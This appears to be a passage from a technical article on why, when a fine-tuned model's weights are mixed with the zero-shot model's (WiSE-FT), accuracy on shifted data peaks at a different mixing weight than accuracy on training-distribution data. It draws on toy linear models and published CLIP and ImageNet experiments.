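The two original models do about equally badly at the second hospital, but the zero-shot model's loss comes entirely from the shadow, while nearly all of the fine-tuned model's loss comes from the marker. As α grows from 0, the shadow weight improves and the marker weight gets worse. The marker adds little loss at first, because the square of a small error is tiny. At α = 0.49 the two effects cancel and the loss stops falling, though the mixture still has too little weight on the shadow and some weight on a useless marker. At the first hospital the marker is useful, so the loss keeps falling until α = 0.82.

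When both distributions have the same Σ, subtracting one peak from the other gives

peak gap = vᵀΣ(θ*in − θ*shifted) / (vᵀΣv).

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.61 = 0.33. The marker's optimal weight is 0.4 higher at the first hospital, and fine-tuning raised the marker's weight by 0.5. The peaks differ only because both numbers are nonzero. If fine-tuning had left the marker's weight at zero, both peaks would be at 0.83.

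The zero-shot model in this example relies on no cue, whereas both models in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2023) rely on cues, some of which differ between the models.

### Overfitting lowers both peaks

The in-distribution peak is below 1 because fine-tuning overshot the first hospital's best weights. If it had stopped exactly at those weights, the in-distribution peak would be at 1 and the shifted peak at 0.61, so the peaks would differ even without overshoot.

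Random errors have the same effect as overshoot. A model overfits when it learns accidents of its training sample, such as mistakes in the labels. Suppose that the fine-tuned weights are θ* plus a random error ε that averages zero, and let d = θ* − θ0 be the distance that fine-tuning should have covered. With Σ = I, the average loss at α is (1 − α)²‖d‖² + α²·E‖ε‖², where E‖ε‖² is the average squared size of the error. It is lowest at

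α = ‖d‖² / (‖d‖² + E‖ε‖²),

which is below 1 whenever there is any error. Moving back slightly from the fine-tuned model removes some of the error and gives up very little of what the model learned. So overfitting can explain why a mixture beats the fine-tuned model even on in-distribution data.

Overfitting alone can't separate the two peaks. It changes θ1 and therefore v, but v is the same for both kinds of data. If Σ and θ* are also the same, the projection formula gives the same peak for both. Overfitting does separate the best α for the training images from the best α for new images, but this applies to new images of both kinds. More overshoot can also bring the peaks closer together. If fine-tuning had gone twice as far, to (1.7, 1.0), the peaks would be at 0.41 and 0.25, which are 0.16 apart.

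Overfitting can contribute to a gap between the peaks when the inputs also change. Suppose staff at the first hospital also pick the corner at random, and the fine-tuned model's marker weight of 0.5 arose by chance from a small training set. The best weights are then (1, 0) at both hospitals, and both peaks are at 0.49. But if the second hospital uses markers twice as large, so that the input is +2 or −2, the marker's variance is 4 and an error in its weight adds four times as much to the loss. The shifted peak drops to 0.30/(0.36 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.22.

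Some evidence suggests that random error isn't the main cause in real models. In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han averaged the weights of 50 fine-tuned models, which removes most of the differences between runs. They then mapped the test error on the plane through the pretrained weights, one fine-tuned model and this average. The lowest error on each shifted set was on the line from the pretrained weights to the average, so removing the noise did improve the mixtures. But the minima were still at different points on that line, with ImageNetV2's close to ImageNet's and ImageNet-A's much closer to the pretrained model.

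This doesn't fully rule out overfitting, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all 50 runs share. Experiments that change the fine-tuning run are a more direct test.

Jang and colleagues also derive a mixing ratio by projection, but they project the centre of the fine-tuned weights, not the best weights for a particular distribution. For two fine-tuned models whose changes from the pretrained weights have equal length and form an angle φ, the ratio is 2cos φ/(1 + cos φ). This ratio is the same for every test set, so it can't produce a gap between the in-distribution and shifted accuracy peaks.

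### Shifts that remove or reverse the gap

The usual order of the peaks does not always hold, even in this small model. In the table, only the second hospital changes. The two models and the first hospital stay fixed, with the in-distribution peak at 0.82.

| Second hospital | Marker's variance | Best weights | Shifted peak | Peak gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random corners | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.49 | 0.33 |
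| Random corners, markers twice as large | 4 | (1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Left and right swapped | 1 | (1, −0.4) | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| No markers | 0 | 1 on the shadow | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Same practice as the first | 1 | (1, 0.4) | 0.82 | 0 |
| Same practice, shadows matter more | 1 | (1.5, 0.4) | 1 | −0.18 |

On data without markers, the fine-tuned model's unwanted weight on the cue multiplies zero, so it does not reduce accuracy and the gap disappears. Relying on a cue reduces accuracy most where the cue still varies but its correlation with the label has vanished or reversed.

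In the last row the formula gives 1.31, so the best available mixture is the fine-tuned model. Severity at this hospital depends more strongly on the shadow than it did in the fine-tuning data, so even the fine-tuned model gives the shadow too little weight. Mixing in the zero-shot model would lower that weight further.

We should still expect the shifted peak to come before the in-distribution peak most of the time. Fine-tuning moves the weights towards the best values for its own data, so the in-distribution peak lies far along the path. The shifted peak comes later only if shifted accuracy is highest after an even larger move in the same direction.

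### A theory with more weights than examples

The closest published theory is in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Hao, Pan and colleagues, 2025). They also analyse linear regression with squared error, but they imitate a large neural network by using far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly. Their pretrained model has the smallest weights that fit the Task 1 data. Their fine-tuned model has the weights closest to the pretrained ones that fit the Task 2 data perfectly. It therefore also fits the noise in Task 2's labels, and they call the resulting damage "overadaptation". A gentler version adds a penalty on the distance from the pretrained weights, with strength λ, as a stand-in for stopping training early.

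The true weights of each task are a shared part plus a random part of its own. This resembles the stable feature and the cue, except that both parts are spread over all the inputs. They further assume that the inputs vary a lot in a few directions and slightly in very many, that Task 2 involves far fewer directions than Task 1, and that the noise in Task 2's labels is comparable to the difference between the tasks. Under these conditions, they prove three results that hold with high probability:

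- On Task 2, fine-tuning with a suitable penalty beats fine-tuning without one, and both beat the pretrained model.
- On the sum of the two tasks' losses, averaging the penalised model with the pretrained model beats the penalised model, for every α from a certain threshold up to 1.
- On Task 2 alone, such an average also beats the fine-tuned model, as long as the penalty is weaker than a value λ′.

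In the condition on the penalty, λ′ is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of examples and by the variance of the task-specific weights. Setting λ = λ′ in Hao and colleagues' expression for Task 2's best α gives exactly 1, though the paper doesn't include this step. So for Task 2, averaging makes up for a penalty that is too weak but doesn't help when the penalty is already ideal. Hao and colleagues tested the third result in simulations with 10,000 weights and a few dozen examples. They set λ to 10⁻⁷, far below the best value of 10⁻⁴ from their other simulation, because practitioners can't easily find the best penalty.

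The theorem doesn't state an order for the peaks, but the approximate losses in its proof imply one. Task 1's loss grows in proportion to α², so it is lowest at α = 0. Task 2's loss has one term that falls as the model learns the task and another that grows with α² as it absorbs noise, so it is lowest somewhere in between. (Their sum is lowest at exactly half of Task 2's best α.)

This is the usual order, but Task 1 is the pretraining task, not a shifted version of Task 2. The pretrained model is already nearly ideal on Task 1, so θ* nearly equals θ0 and the projection formula gives a peak near zero. On ImageNet's shifted sets, mixtures usually beat the zero-shot model by several points, which can't happen on Task 1. The theory explains forgetting and an in-distribution peak below 1, but it doesn't predict where the shifted peak should be.

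Hao and colleagues also fine-tuned three language models on Dolly, a collection of instructions with example responses. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With a penalty | With a penalty, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.68 | 5.84 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 6.57 | 6.81 | 7.10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.52 | 6.59 | 6.83 |

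This table uses a penalty on the size of the weights. When the penalty was instead on the distance from the pretrained weights, as in the theory, averaging added 0.07, 0.16 and 0.24. The improvements for Llama are not much larger than the noise. Its averaged model scored between 5.84 and 6.01 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the lowest score equals the score without averaging. The gains for the other two models are larger, but the paper reports repeated runs only for Llama.

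The researchers chose α from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, using 600 practice conversations that GPT-4 wrote in the style of MT-Bench. The averaged Llama models also offered a better trade-off between MT-Bench and two tests of general knowledge and common sense, MMLU and Commonsense-QA. But the plots show the benchmarks against each other rather than against α, so we can't tell from them where each one peaks. It's also unclear which benchmark would count as in-distribution, since MT-Bench's questions don't come from Dolly.

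### From squared error to accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, whereas squared error also depends on how high the scores are. Suppose the model in the hospital example only has to decide whether a patient's severity is above or below average. Then only the sign of its estimate matters, so doubling both weights changes nothing. The zero-shot weights (0.5, 0) always give the same sign as the second hospital's best weights (1, 0). If the noise in severity is as likely to be positive as negative, no other weights can do better there, so accuracy is already highest at α = 0. At the first hospital, accuracy is highest when the marker's weight is 0.4 times the shadow's, at α = 0.77. The peaks are in the same order as under squared error, but the gap between them grows from 0.33 to 0.77. The shifted peak is now exactly at the zero-shot model, which rarely happens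 in real sweeps.

Accuracy also needn't be concave along the path between the two endpoints. In a linear model, the squared error at the midpoint is never higher than the average of the errors at the endpoints, on any data. But CLIP's accuracy on Camelyon was lower at the midpoint than the average of its accuracies at the endpoints.

The other weak point is the assumption of linearity. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the logits are exactly linear in α, so the only difficulty is with accuracy. For a whole network, Hao and colleagues rely on a first-order approximation, which treats the output as a linear function of the weights near the pretrained model. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested this approximation on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*. They fine-tuned CLIP separately on eight tasks and applied the same weight changes to a linear approximation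 of the network. On single tasks, the approximation was significantly less accurate than the real fine-tuned models.

Another test combined all eight weight changes in one model, with the scaling factor tuned separately for the real ViT-B/16 and its linear approximation. The real network averaged 75.5% accuracy over the eight tasks and the approximation 65.0%, compared with 55.2% before fine-tuning, so the linear part produced about half of the improvement in that test. The hospital example can show how a gap arises and which kinds of shift would reverse it, but we shouldn't use it to predict the α at which a deep network's accuracy peaks.

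### Two peaks between independently trained networks

A deep network's accuracy can even have two peaks along the path, as Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) found in *BUMP*. They trained 100 very wide ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 from separate random starts, grouped them into 50 pairs, and reordered the units of one network in each pair to match the other. This reordering removes much of the mismatch that normally ruins averages of separately trained networks. Accuracy then rose slightly on moving away from either network, peaked near α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, and fell towards the middle.

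The gains are small but consistent. With α fixed at 0.1 or 0.9, they averaged 0.18 points, compared with 0.12 for networks half as wide and 0.05 for networks a quarter as wide. Without the reordering, accuracy at a fixed α fell slightly. Moving the same distance in a random direction didn't help either, so the gain depends on moving towards another trained network.

A linear model with squared error can't produce this shape, because its curve is always concave. The shape also differs from those in the six ImageNet sweeps, where the midpoint was always above the average of the endpoints. Kiss and colleagues used only in-distribution test images, so their results don't show whether these peaks would move on shifted data.

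The gains seem to have a different source too. When the mixture was close to one network, it changed about 120 of that network's 10,000 predictions, nearly always to the network's second-ranked answer. About 60 of these changes corrected a mistake and 40 introduced one. The corrected answers matched the other network's top answer hardly more often than an unrelated third network's, so the corrections don't seem to come from the other network's answers.

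## Experiments that change the fine-tuning run or the pretraining data

In the linear model, the peak gap came from a misleading cue, because fine-tuning gave weight to a marker that was informative at only one hospital. The gap could also arise without such a cue, since training on photographs may damage what a model learned about sketches in pretraining. Mixing in the zero-shot weights would then improve accuracy on sketches by restoring what was lost. An α sweep looks much the same in both cases, so we can't use it to determine which explanation is right.

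Experiments that change one of the endpoints are more informative. Researchers have varied the fine-tuning run, which changes θ1, and the pretraining data, which changes θ0 and every model derived from it.

### Fast and slow fine-tuning

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 for ten passes through ImageNet at learning rates of 3·10⁻⁶ and 3·10⁻⁵. This tenfold change moved ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but moved accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8 points. Raising the rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and reduced accuracy on shifted data by 8.

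We can use the parabola formula to estimate roughly how this moves the peaks (the estimate is ours, not a published result). The peak is at 1/2 + Δ/(8g), and g was about 7 for this model on both kinds of data. If g stays the same, lowering Δ by 8 points moves the shifted peak by 8/56 = 0.14 towards the zero-shot model, while a change of 0.3 points moves the ImageNet peak by less than 0.01. In reality g would change too, because a higher learning rate tends to move the weights further from where they started. Even so, two runs with similar ImageNet results could have quite different shifted peaks.

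It's less clear what went wrong in the faster run. Dataset-specific cues help on ImageNet, so a run that learned many more of them should score noticeably higher there, but the difference was only 0.3 points. This is weak evidence for damage over cues, because a cue can also replace a stable feature. If the marker and the shadow on the X-ray nearly always agreed, a model could switch from the shadow to the marker with almost no change in accuracy at the first hospital.

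Wortsman and colleagues also varied other settings, including the length of training and a penalty on the distance from the zero-shot weights. Only methods that average weights, either WiSE-FT or a running average of the weights during training, matched the best mixtures. This suggests that the problem isn't merely that fine-tuning goes too far, because stopping sooner or penalising distance should then have worked about as well as averaging.

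According to the overfitting formula from the linear model, the best α should be small with few fine-tuning images and grow with more, on both in-distribution and shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues report that averaging still improves performance when fine-tuning data are scarce.

### Robustness fades during training

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned image classifiers on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 after pretraining on datasets as large as JFT. After every pass through the fine-tuning data, they measured effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted data than expected for an ordinary classifier with the same in-distribution accuracy.

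Pretrained models rose above the line partway through fine-tuning, then fell back towards it. By the end, they had lost this advantage on ImageNetV2 but kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random weights never rose much above the line.

This isn't yet a shifted peak, because accuracy on shifted data was still rising while effective robustness fell.

The models' individual predictions also changed. About 4.8% of ImageNet's test images were misclassified by every standard classifier in the comparison. At the point in fine-tuning when its robustness was highest, the best pretrained model got 237 of these images right, or about 10%. By the end of fine-tuning, its right and wrong answers matched those of the standard classifiers more closely. The model seems to have learned the same tendencies as other networks trained on ImageNet, since random damage would be unlikely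 to cause this shift. However, the researchers found no common pattern in the 237 images.

Another experiment tested forgetting directly. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet had 69% accuracy on ImageNet, which fell to 39% after the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 to 92% accuracy. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, a technique called a replay buffer, kept ImageNet accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness than fine-tuning without them.

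So a model can retain most of its pretraining task and still lose its robustness. This is good evidence that forgetting didn't cause the loss in that test, but the shifted data were CIFAR-10.1, which closely copies CIFAR-10, as ImageNetV2 does ImageNet, and contains no unusual style of image for the model to forget. A more relevant test would replay sketches to CLIP while fine-tuning it on photographs.

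### Damage without any cue

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate on sketches even if the training data contains no sketches and no misleading cue to learn. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a two-layer linear model. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and a last layer v turns the features into the output vᵀBx. The correct function is the same on all data, so no input is a misleading cue.

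If the training inputs cover only some directions, gradient descent changes the feature extractor B only in those directions, and the features for inputs outside them stay the same. All inputs share the last layer v, so when v adapts to the changed features, it no longer fits the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this "feature distortion".

A single-layer model like the one in the hospital example can't do this, because the weight on an input that is always zero in training never changes. The smallest two-layer version has three weights, v, b1 and b2 (their values are again invented). The output is v·b1 on a photograph and v·b2 on a sketch, and the correct output is 1 on both. The zero-shot model has v = 1, b1 = 0.5 and b2 = 0.9.

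The model is now fine-tuned on photographs alone, using very small steps. The gradient for v is proportional to b1, and the gradient for b1 is proportional to v, so v² and b1² grow by equal amounts and v² − b1² stays at 0.75. Training stops when v·b1 = 1, at v = 1.20 and b1 = 0.83. b2 stays at 0.9, but the output on sketches is now 1.20 × 0.9 = 1.08.

| α | Output on photographs | Output on sketches |
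|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.55 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The mixture is best on photographs at α = 1 and on sketches at α = 0.55. This peak gap of 0.45 appears even though the model has no cue to rely on, so a gap alone doesn't show that fine-tuning learned a cue.

Kumar and colleagues then tested real networks on ten shifted test sets, comparing full fine-tuning with tuning only the last layer. Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution and 59.3% on shifted data, while tuning only the last layer averaged 82.9% and 66.2%. The fine-tuning sets ranged from about 20,000 images to more than a million, so small samples can't be the whole explanation.

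They also gave full fine-tuning an unfair advantage by using accuracy on the shifted test data to choose its learning rate and stopping point. If its only problem were overfitting late in training, this should have fixed it. But its shifted accuracy rose only to 61.3%, while the last-layer method reached 67.1% under the same rule. This tests overfitting more directly than the 50-run average could, and it suggests that overfitting is not the main cause.

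The evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs whose shifted images show different subgroups (such as brown bears instead of black bears), fine-tuning moved the features of in-distribution images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The in-distribution features moved more, as predicted, but only by about 13%. In the theory, which uses a linear model, features in directions outside the training data don't move at all. Real networks share most of their weights between familiar and unfamiliar images, so fine-tuning on familiar images can also damage the features of unfamiliar ones.

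The theory also gives two conditions under which the damage shouldn't matter, and experiments supported both. When the pretrained features are poor, they are worth changing, and with a weaker pretrained model, full fine-tuning beat last-layer tuning on Living-17's shifted images, by 71% to 66%. When the test images resemble the training images, changing the features does little harm, and full fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, by 92.3% to 82.7%.

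### A good last layer limits the damage

In these experiments, full fine-tuning started from a random last layer. A random layer has to change a lot, and the features change along with it. Kumar and colleagues instead trained the last layer first and then the whole network. This raised average accuracy to 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% on shifted data, and on Living-17 the features changed less than a tenth as much as they did when starting from a random last layer.

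WiSE-FT fine-tunes from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which is already a good last layer, so the theory predicts less damage to its fine-tuned models. Wortsman et al. and Kumar et al. both fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, so we can put their accuracies in one table. The zero-shot column and the column for tuning from the zero-shot classifier come from Wortsman et al., and the other two come from Kumar et al.

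| Test set | Zero-shot | Last layer only | All layers, from zero-shot classifier | All layers, from random last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 70.6 | 65.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.4 | 46.3 | 40.5 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 45.7 | 36.7 | 27.8 |

Starting from a random last layer lowers accuracy by 13 more points on ImageNet-R and 9 more on ImageNet-A than starting from a good one, with almost no difference on ImageNet. This fits the theory, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two groups used different training settings, and the learning rate alone can shift these accuracies by 8 points, as we have just seen. Even with a good last layer, accuracy on ImageNet-R still fell by 12 points, about half of the loss with a random one.

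In the column for the last layer alone, the encoder didn't change, so fine-tuning can't have erased any of its features. Accuracy still fell on ImageNet-R, Sketch and ImageNet-A, because the new last layer weighs those features in a way that suits ImageNet better than drawings. We would expect this from learned cues, though we can't tell from it what the cues are.

Tuning all layers from the zero-shot classifier was no worse than tuning just one on ImageNet Sketch, but 9 points worse on ImageNet-A. With the large CLIP model, tuning all layers lost a further 0.8 points on Sketch and 10.7 on ImageNet-A. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-A's photographs, whereas Sketch should have had the biggest loss if the main harm from changing the encoder were that CLIP lost what it had learned about drawings. An ImageNet-trained network had misclassified all of these photographs, so patterns learned from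 ImageNet fail on them almost by construction, and a model that adopts those patterns should do badly there.

### How many sketches had CLIP already seen?

The zero-shot model, CLIP, was pretrained on images from the web, which is full of cartoons, logos and drawings. Sketches may therefore have been common in its pretraining data, and fine-tuning on ImageNet would then move the model away from images it already handled well.

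The first step was to show that the pretraining images affect robustness. CLIP differs from older classifiers in several ways, including its dataset size, its use of captions and its training objective. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences one at a time in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. In one test, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels. The network trained on captions was no more robust than the one trained on labels.

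Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They pretrained a network on the images alone, then trained it to recognize ImageNet's classes using labels found by searching the captions for class names. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted data, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same images with full captions. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its training distribution. But comparing whole datasets doesn't show which images in them are responsible.

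#### Removing the closest matches

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so later experiments used LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% have near-duplicates in ImageNet's training set.

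To remove the advantage, they then trained a new CLIP model from scratch on filtered data. They started with a version of LAION without duplicates, about 200 million images, plus ImageNet's training images. For each test image, they used the similarity of CLIP's image vectors to find the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.

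| Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| 8.3 million close to Sketch | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| 5.7 million close to ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| 12.4 million close to any of six test sets | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

CLIP's accuracy on Sketch fell by 5.4 points, to 44.8%, when researchers removed Sketch's closest matches from the pretraining data. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14% on Sketch. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

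The filter still left many drawings in the data. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other animals. A model could learn from those how line drawings work.

#### Removing the whole style

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, then trained classifiers on most of these labels to sort the rest of the dataset. Renditions, such as drawings and paintings, made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION, or 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. The filter in the 2023 experiment had barely reduced the share of renditions in LAION, as they still made up at least 6.4% of the images left after 12.4 million were removed.

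They then built a training set of 57 million images that their classifiers labeled as natural with high confidence, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on it. For comparison, they trained the same network on 57 million random LAION images, and on a set of equal size in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images. They also cleaned the test sets, since many contained images of the wrong kind. The accuracies below are averages over several cleaned test sets.

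| Pretraining data (57 million images each) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random LAION images | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images rose slightly. The natural-only set also excludes many ambiguous images, such as collages, so the drop from 39.6% to 17.8% could have had other causes. The third row controls for this by adding back only the renditions, which recovered all the lost accuracy. The proportional drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which makes it more likely that the result also holds for OpenAI's much larger dataset.

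The high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch probably comes largely from drawings in the pretraining data. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning causes the model to forget what it learned from them, but doesn't show that it does.

Exposure to drawings also can't account for all of the early peaks. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of photographs, and the natural-only CLIP was as robust for its ImageNet accuracy as CLIP trained on ordinary LAION data across ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet together. Yet in the ViT-B/16 sweep, accuracy on ImageNet-A peaked about as early as on ImageNet-R, and accuracy on ObjectNet peaked at the same α as on Sketch. The forgetting account can explain these peaks only if CLIP also forgets unusual photographs. That's possible, because the web contains a wider range of photographs than ImageNet does, but the experiments on renditions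 don't test it.

### An experiment to separate cues from forgetting

The two accounts lead to different predictions for a model that never learned to recognise drawings. We could take the CLIP model trained only on natural images, fine-tune it on ImageNet, and sweep α on the cleaned versions of ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch. The model trained with 13 million renditions would be the comparison, since the two are about equally accurate on natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their trained models, so the experiment needs no new pretraining.

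If accuracy on drawings normally peaks early because fine-tuning erases knowledge of drawings, it should peak much later in the natural-only model, which has little such knowledge to lose. If it peaks early because fine-tuning teaches the model cues that don't work on drawings, those cues shouldn't work for the natural-only model either, so its accuracy on drawings should still start to fall before its ImageNet accuracy does.

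An early peak would be easier to interpret than a late one. The natural-only model starts 23 points lower on renditions than the other model. By the parabola formula, if both models had the same accuracy after fine-tuning and g were 7, this difference alone would move the peak by 23/56 = 0.41 towards the fine-tuned model. A late peak could therefore mean that there was nothing to forget, or that the zero-shot model was too weak on drawings to be worth mixing in, as on Camelyon. The test sets of photographs would help check the comparison, because the two models should have similar peaks on them under either explanation.

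Even if the peak came early, feature distortion could still be the cause. The natural-only model classifies 17.8% of renditions correctly, so some of what it learned from photographs carries over to drawings, and fine-tuning the encoder could damage that too. Repeating the sweep with the encoder frozen would rule this out, because only the last layer could change.

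## Two classifiers on one frozen image encoder

When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the encoder's features stay the same, and averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers is the same as averaging their logits. If accuracy on shifted data still peaks closer to the zero-shot model than in-distribution accuracy does, the cause can't be damaged features or a deep network's non-linear response to averaged weights.

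Averaging can still help because the two models make different mistakes. We can test whether that also explains why the peaks are apart.

### The gap with a frozen encoder

Wortsman and colleagues ran last-layer sweeps for four of their six models, again in steps of 0.05. As before, each gap is the distance between the midpoints of tied ranges.

| Model | ImageNet peak (α) | Shifted peak (α) | Peak gap | Gap when tuned end-to-end |
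|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| ALIGN | 0.80–0.95 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

The gap between the two peaks is wider in all four models than with end-to-end tuning, even though last-layer tuning does less damage to shifted accuracy. With ViT-L/14, last-layer tuning changes accuracy by +8.6 points on ImageNet and −0.8 on the shifted average, compared with +9.6 and −4.7 for end-to-end tuning. But the midpoint gain g is about half as large (2.8 and 2.9 points, compared with 5.4 and 5.95). The parabola formula puts the peak at 1/2 + Δ/(8g), so the same accuracy change Δ moves the peak about twice as far from 1/2. The formula gives 0.88 for ImageNet and 0.47 for the shifted average, close to the measured peaks.

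These curves are rather flat, so the two peaks can be far apart in α without a large loss of accuracy. At α = 0.50, where ViT-L/14 does best on shifted data, ImageNet accuracy is 83.7%, 1.6 points below its best. At α = 0.80, the first of the tied ImageNet peaks, the shifted average is 74.8%, 1.1 points below its best.

The individual test sets follow the pattern from the end-to-end sweeps. For ViT-L/14, accuracy on ImageNetV2 peaks at 0.70–0.80, close to the ImageNet peak. Accuracy peaks at 0.50 on ImageNet-A, 0.40–0.50 on Sketch, 0.30–0.50 on ObjectNet and 0.35 on ImageNet-R, where last-layer tuning does the most harm.

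In *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024) tuned their own last layers on ViT-B/16 and chose α by held-out ImageNet accuracy. The mixture scored 79.9% on ImageNet and averaged 57.8% on the shifted datasets, below the zero-shot model's 58.4%. They also tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, another set of small photographs with nearly the same classes. The chosen mixture matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on both, with 95.8% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on STL-10, so the in-distribution peak was probably at or near α = 1. The zero-shot model scored 98.4% on STL-10, so the shifted peak must have been below 1.

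### Averaging the outputs of whole networks

We can still average outputs when fine-tuning has changed the encoder, but we have to run both networks. Zhu and colleagues did this with the zero-shot model and the fine-tuned ViT-B/16 that Wortsman and colleagues had released, and also averaged the two models' weights for comparison. They varied the mixing coefficient in steps of 0.1 and averaged output probabilities instead of logits.

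| Method | ImageNet peak (α) | Accuracy there | Shifted peak (α) | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output average | 0.5 | 82.2 | 0.3 | 61.8 |
| Weight average | 0.7–0.8 | 82.5 | 0.4 | 63.5 |

The method changes the positions of the peaks but not their order. With output averaging, accuracy peaked at 0.7 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on STL-10.

Weight averaging seems to help more than output averaging on shifted data. At α = 0.5, its average accuracy on shifted data is 6.95 points above the mean of the two endpoints, compared with 4.15 points for output averaging. On ImageNet, the gains are 6.9 points for weight averaging and 7.4 for output averaging.

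The two networks don't need to come from the same pretrained model. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of two image classifiers from the EfficientNet family, trained independently of CLIP. Here α is the EfficientNet's share of the average.

| α | B6, ImageNet | B6, shifted | L2, ImageNet | L2, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84.3 | 75.8 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
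| 0.5 | 86.2 | 75.9 | 87.4 | 78.8 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 72.9 | 88.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 86.5 | 62.3 | 88.3 | 71.5 |

For both classifiers, ImageNet accuracy is highest at α = 0.75 and shifted accuracy at α = 0.5. Four values of α are too few to measure the distance between the peaks, but the usual order, with shifted accuracy peaking at the lower α, seems to require only that one model be better on ImageNet and the other hold up better on shifted data.

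### When exactly one model is right

If both models made the same mistakes, averaging them would not improve accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues therefore measured "prediction diversity", the share of images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly. They also used three other measures, including Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

Researchers found that the zero-shot and last-layer-tuned models make diverse predictions on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, even though they share an encoder. Two last layers tuned on the same images, by contrast, end up almost identical, because the training problem has essentially one solution.

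The accuracies in the sweep give a lower bound on prediction diversity. On ImageNet, the two ViT-L/14 models differ in accuracy by 8.6 points, so exactly one is right on at least 8.6% of images. On the shifted sets they differ by 0.8 points on average, but the mixture at 0.5 beats the zero-shot model by 2.5 points and the fine-tuned model by 3.3. Assuming the mixture gets no image right that both models get wrong, the fine-tuned model alone must be right on at least 2.5% of those sets' images and the zero-shot model alone on at least 3.3%.

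(The average can be right when both models are wrong. If one gives crane, heron and stork logits of 5, 4 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 4 and 5, the average picks heron.)

Wortsman and colleagues then counted how often the mixture at α = 0.5 makes the same prediction as each model on images where the two disagree. The mixture matches the fine-tuned model more often on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

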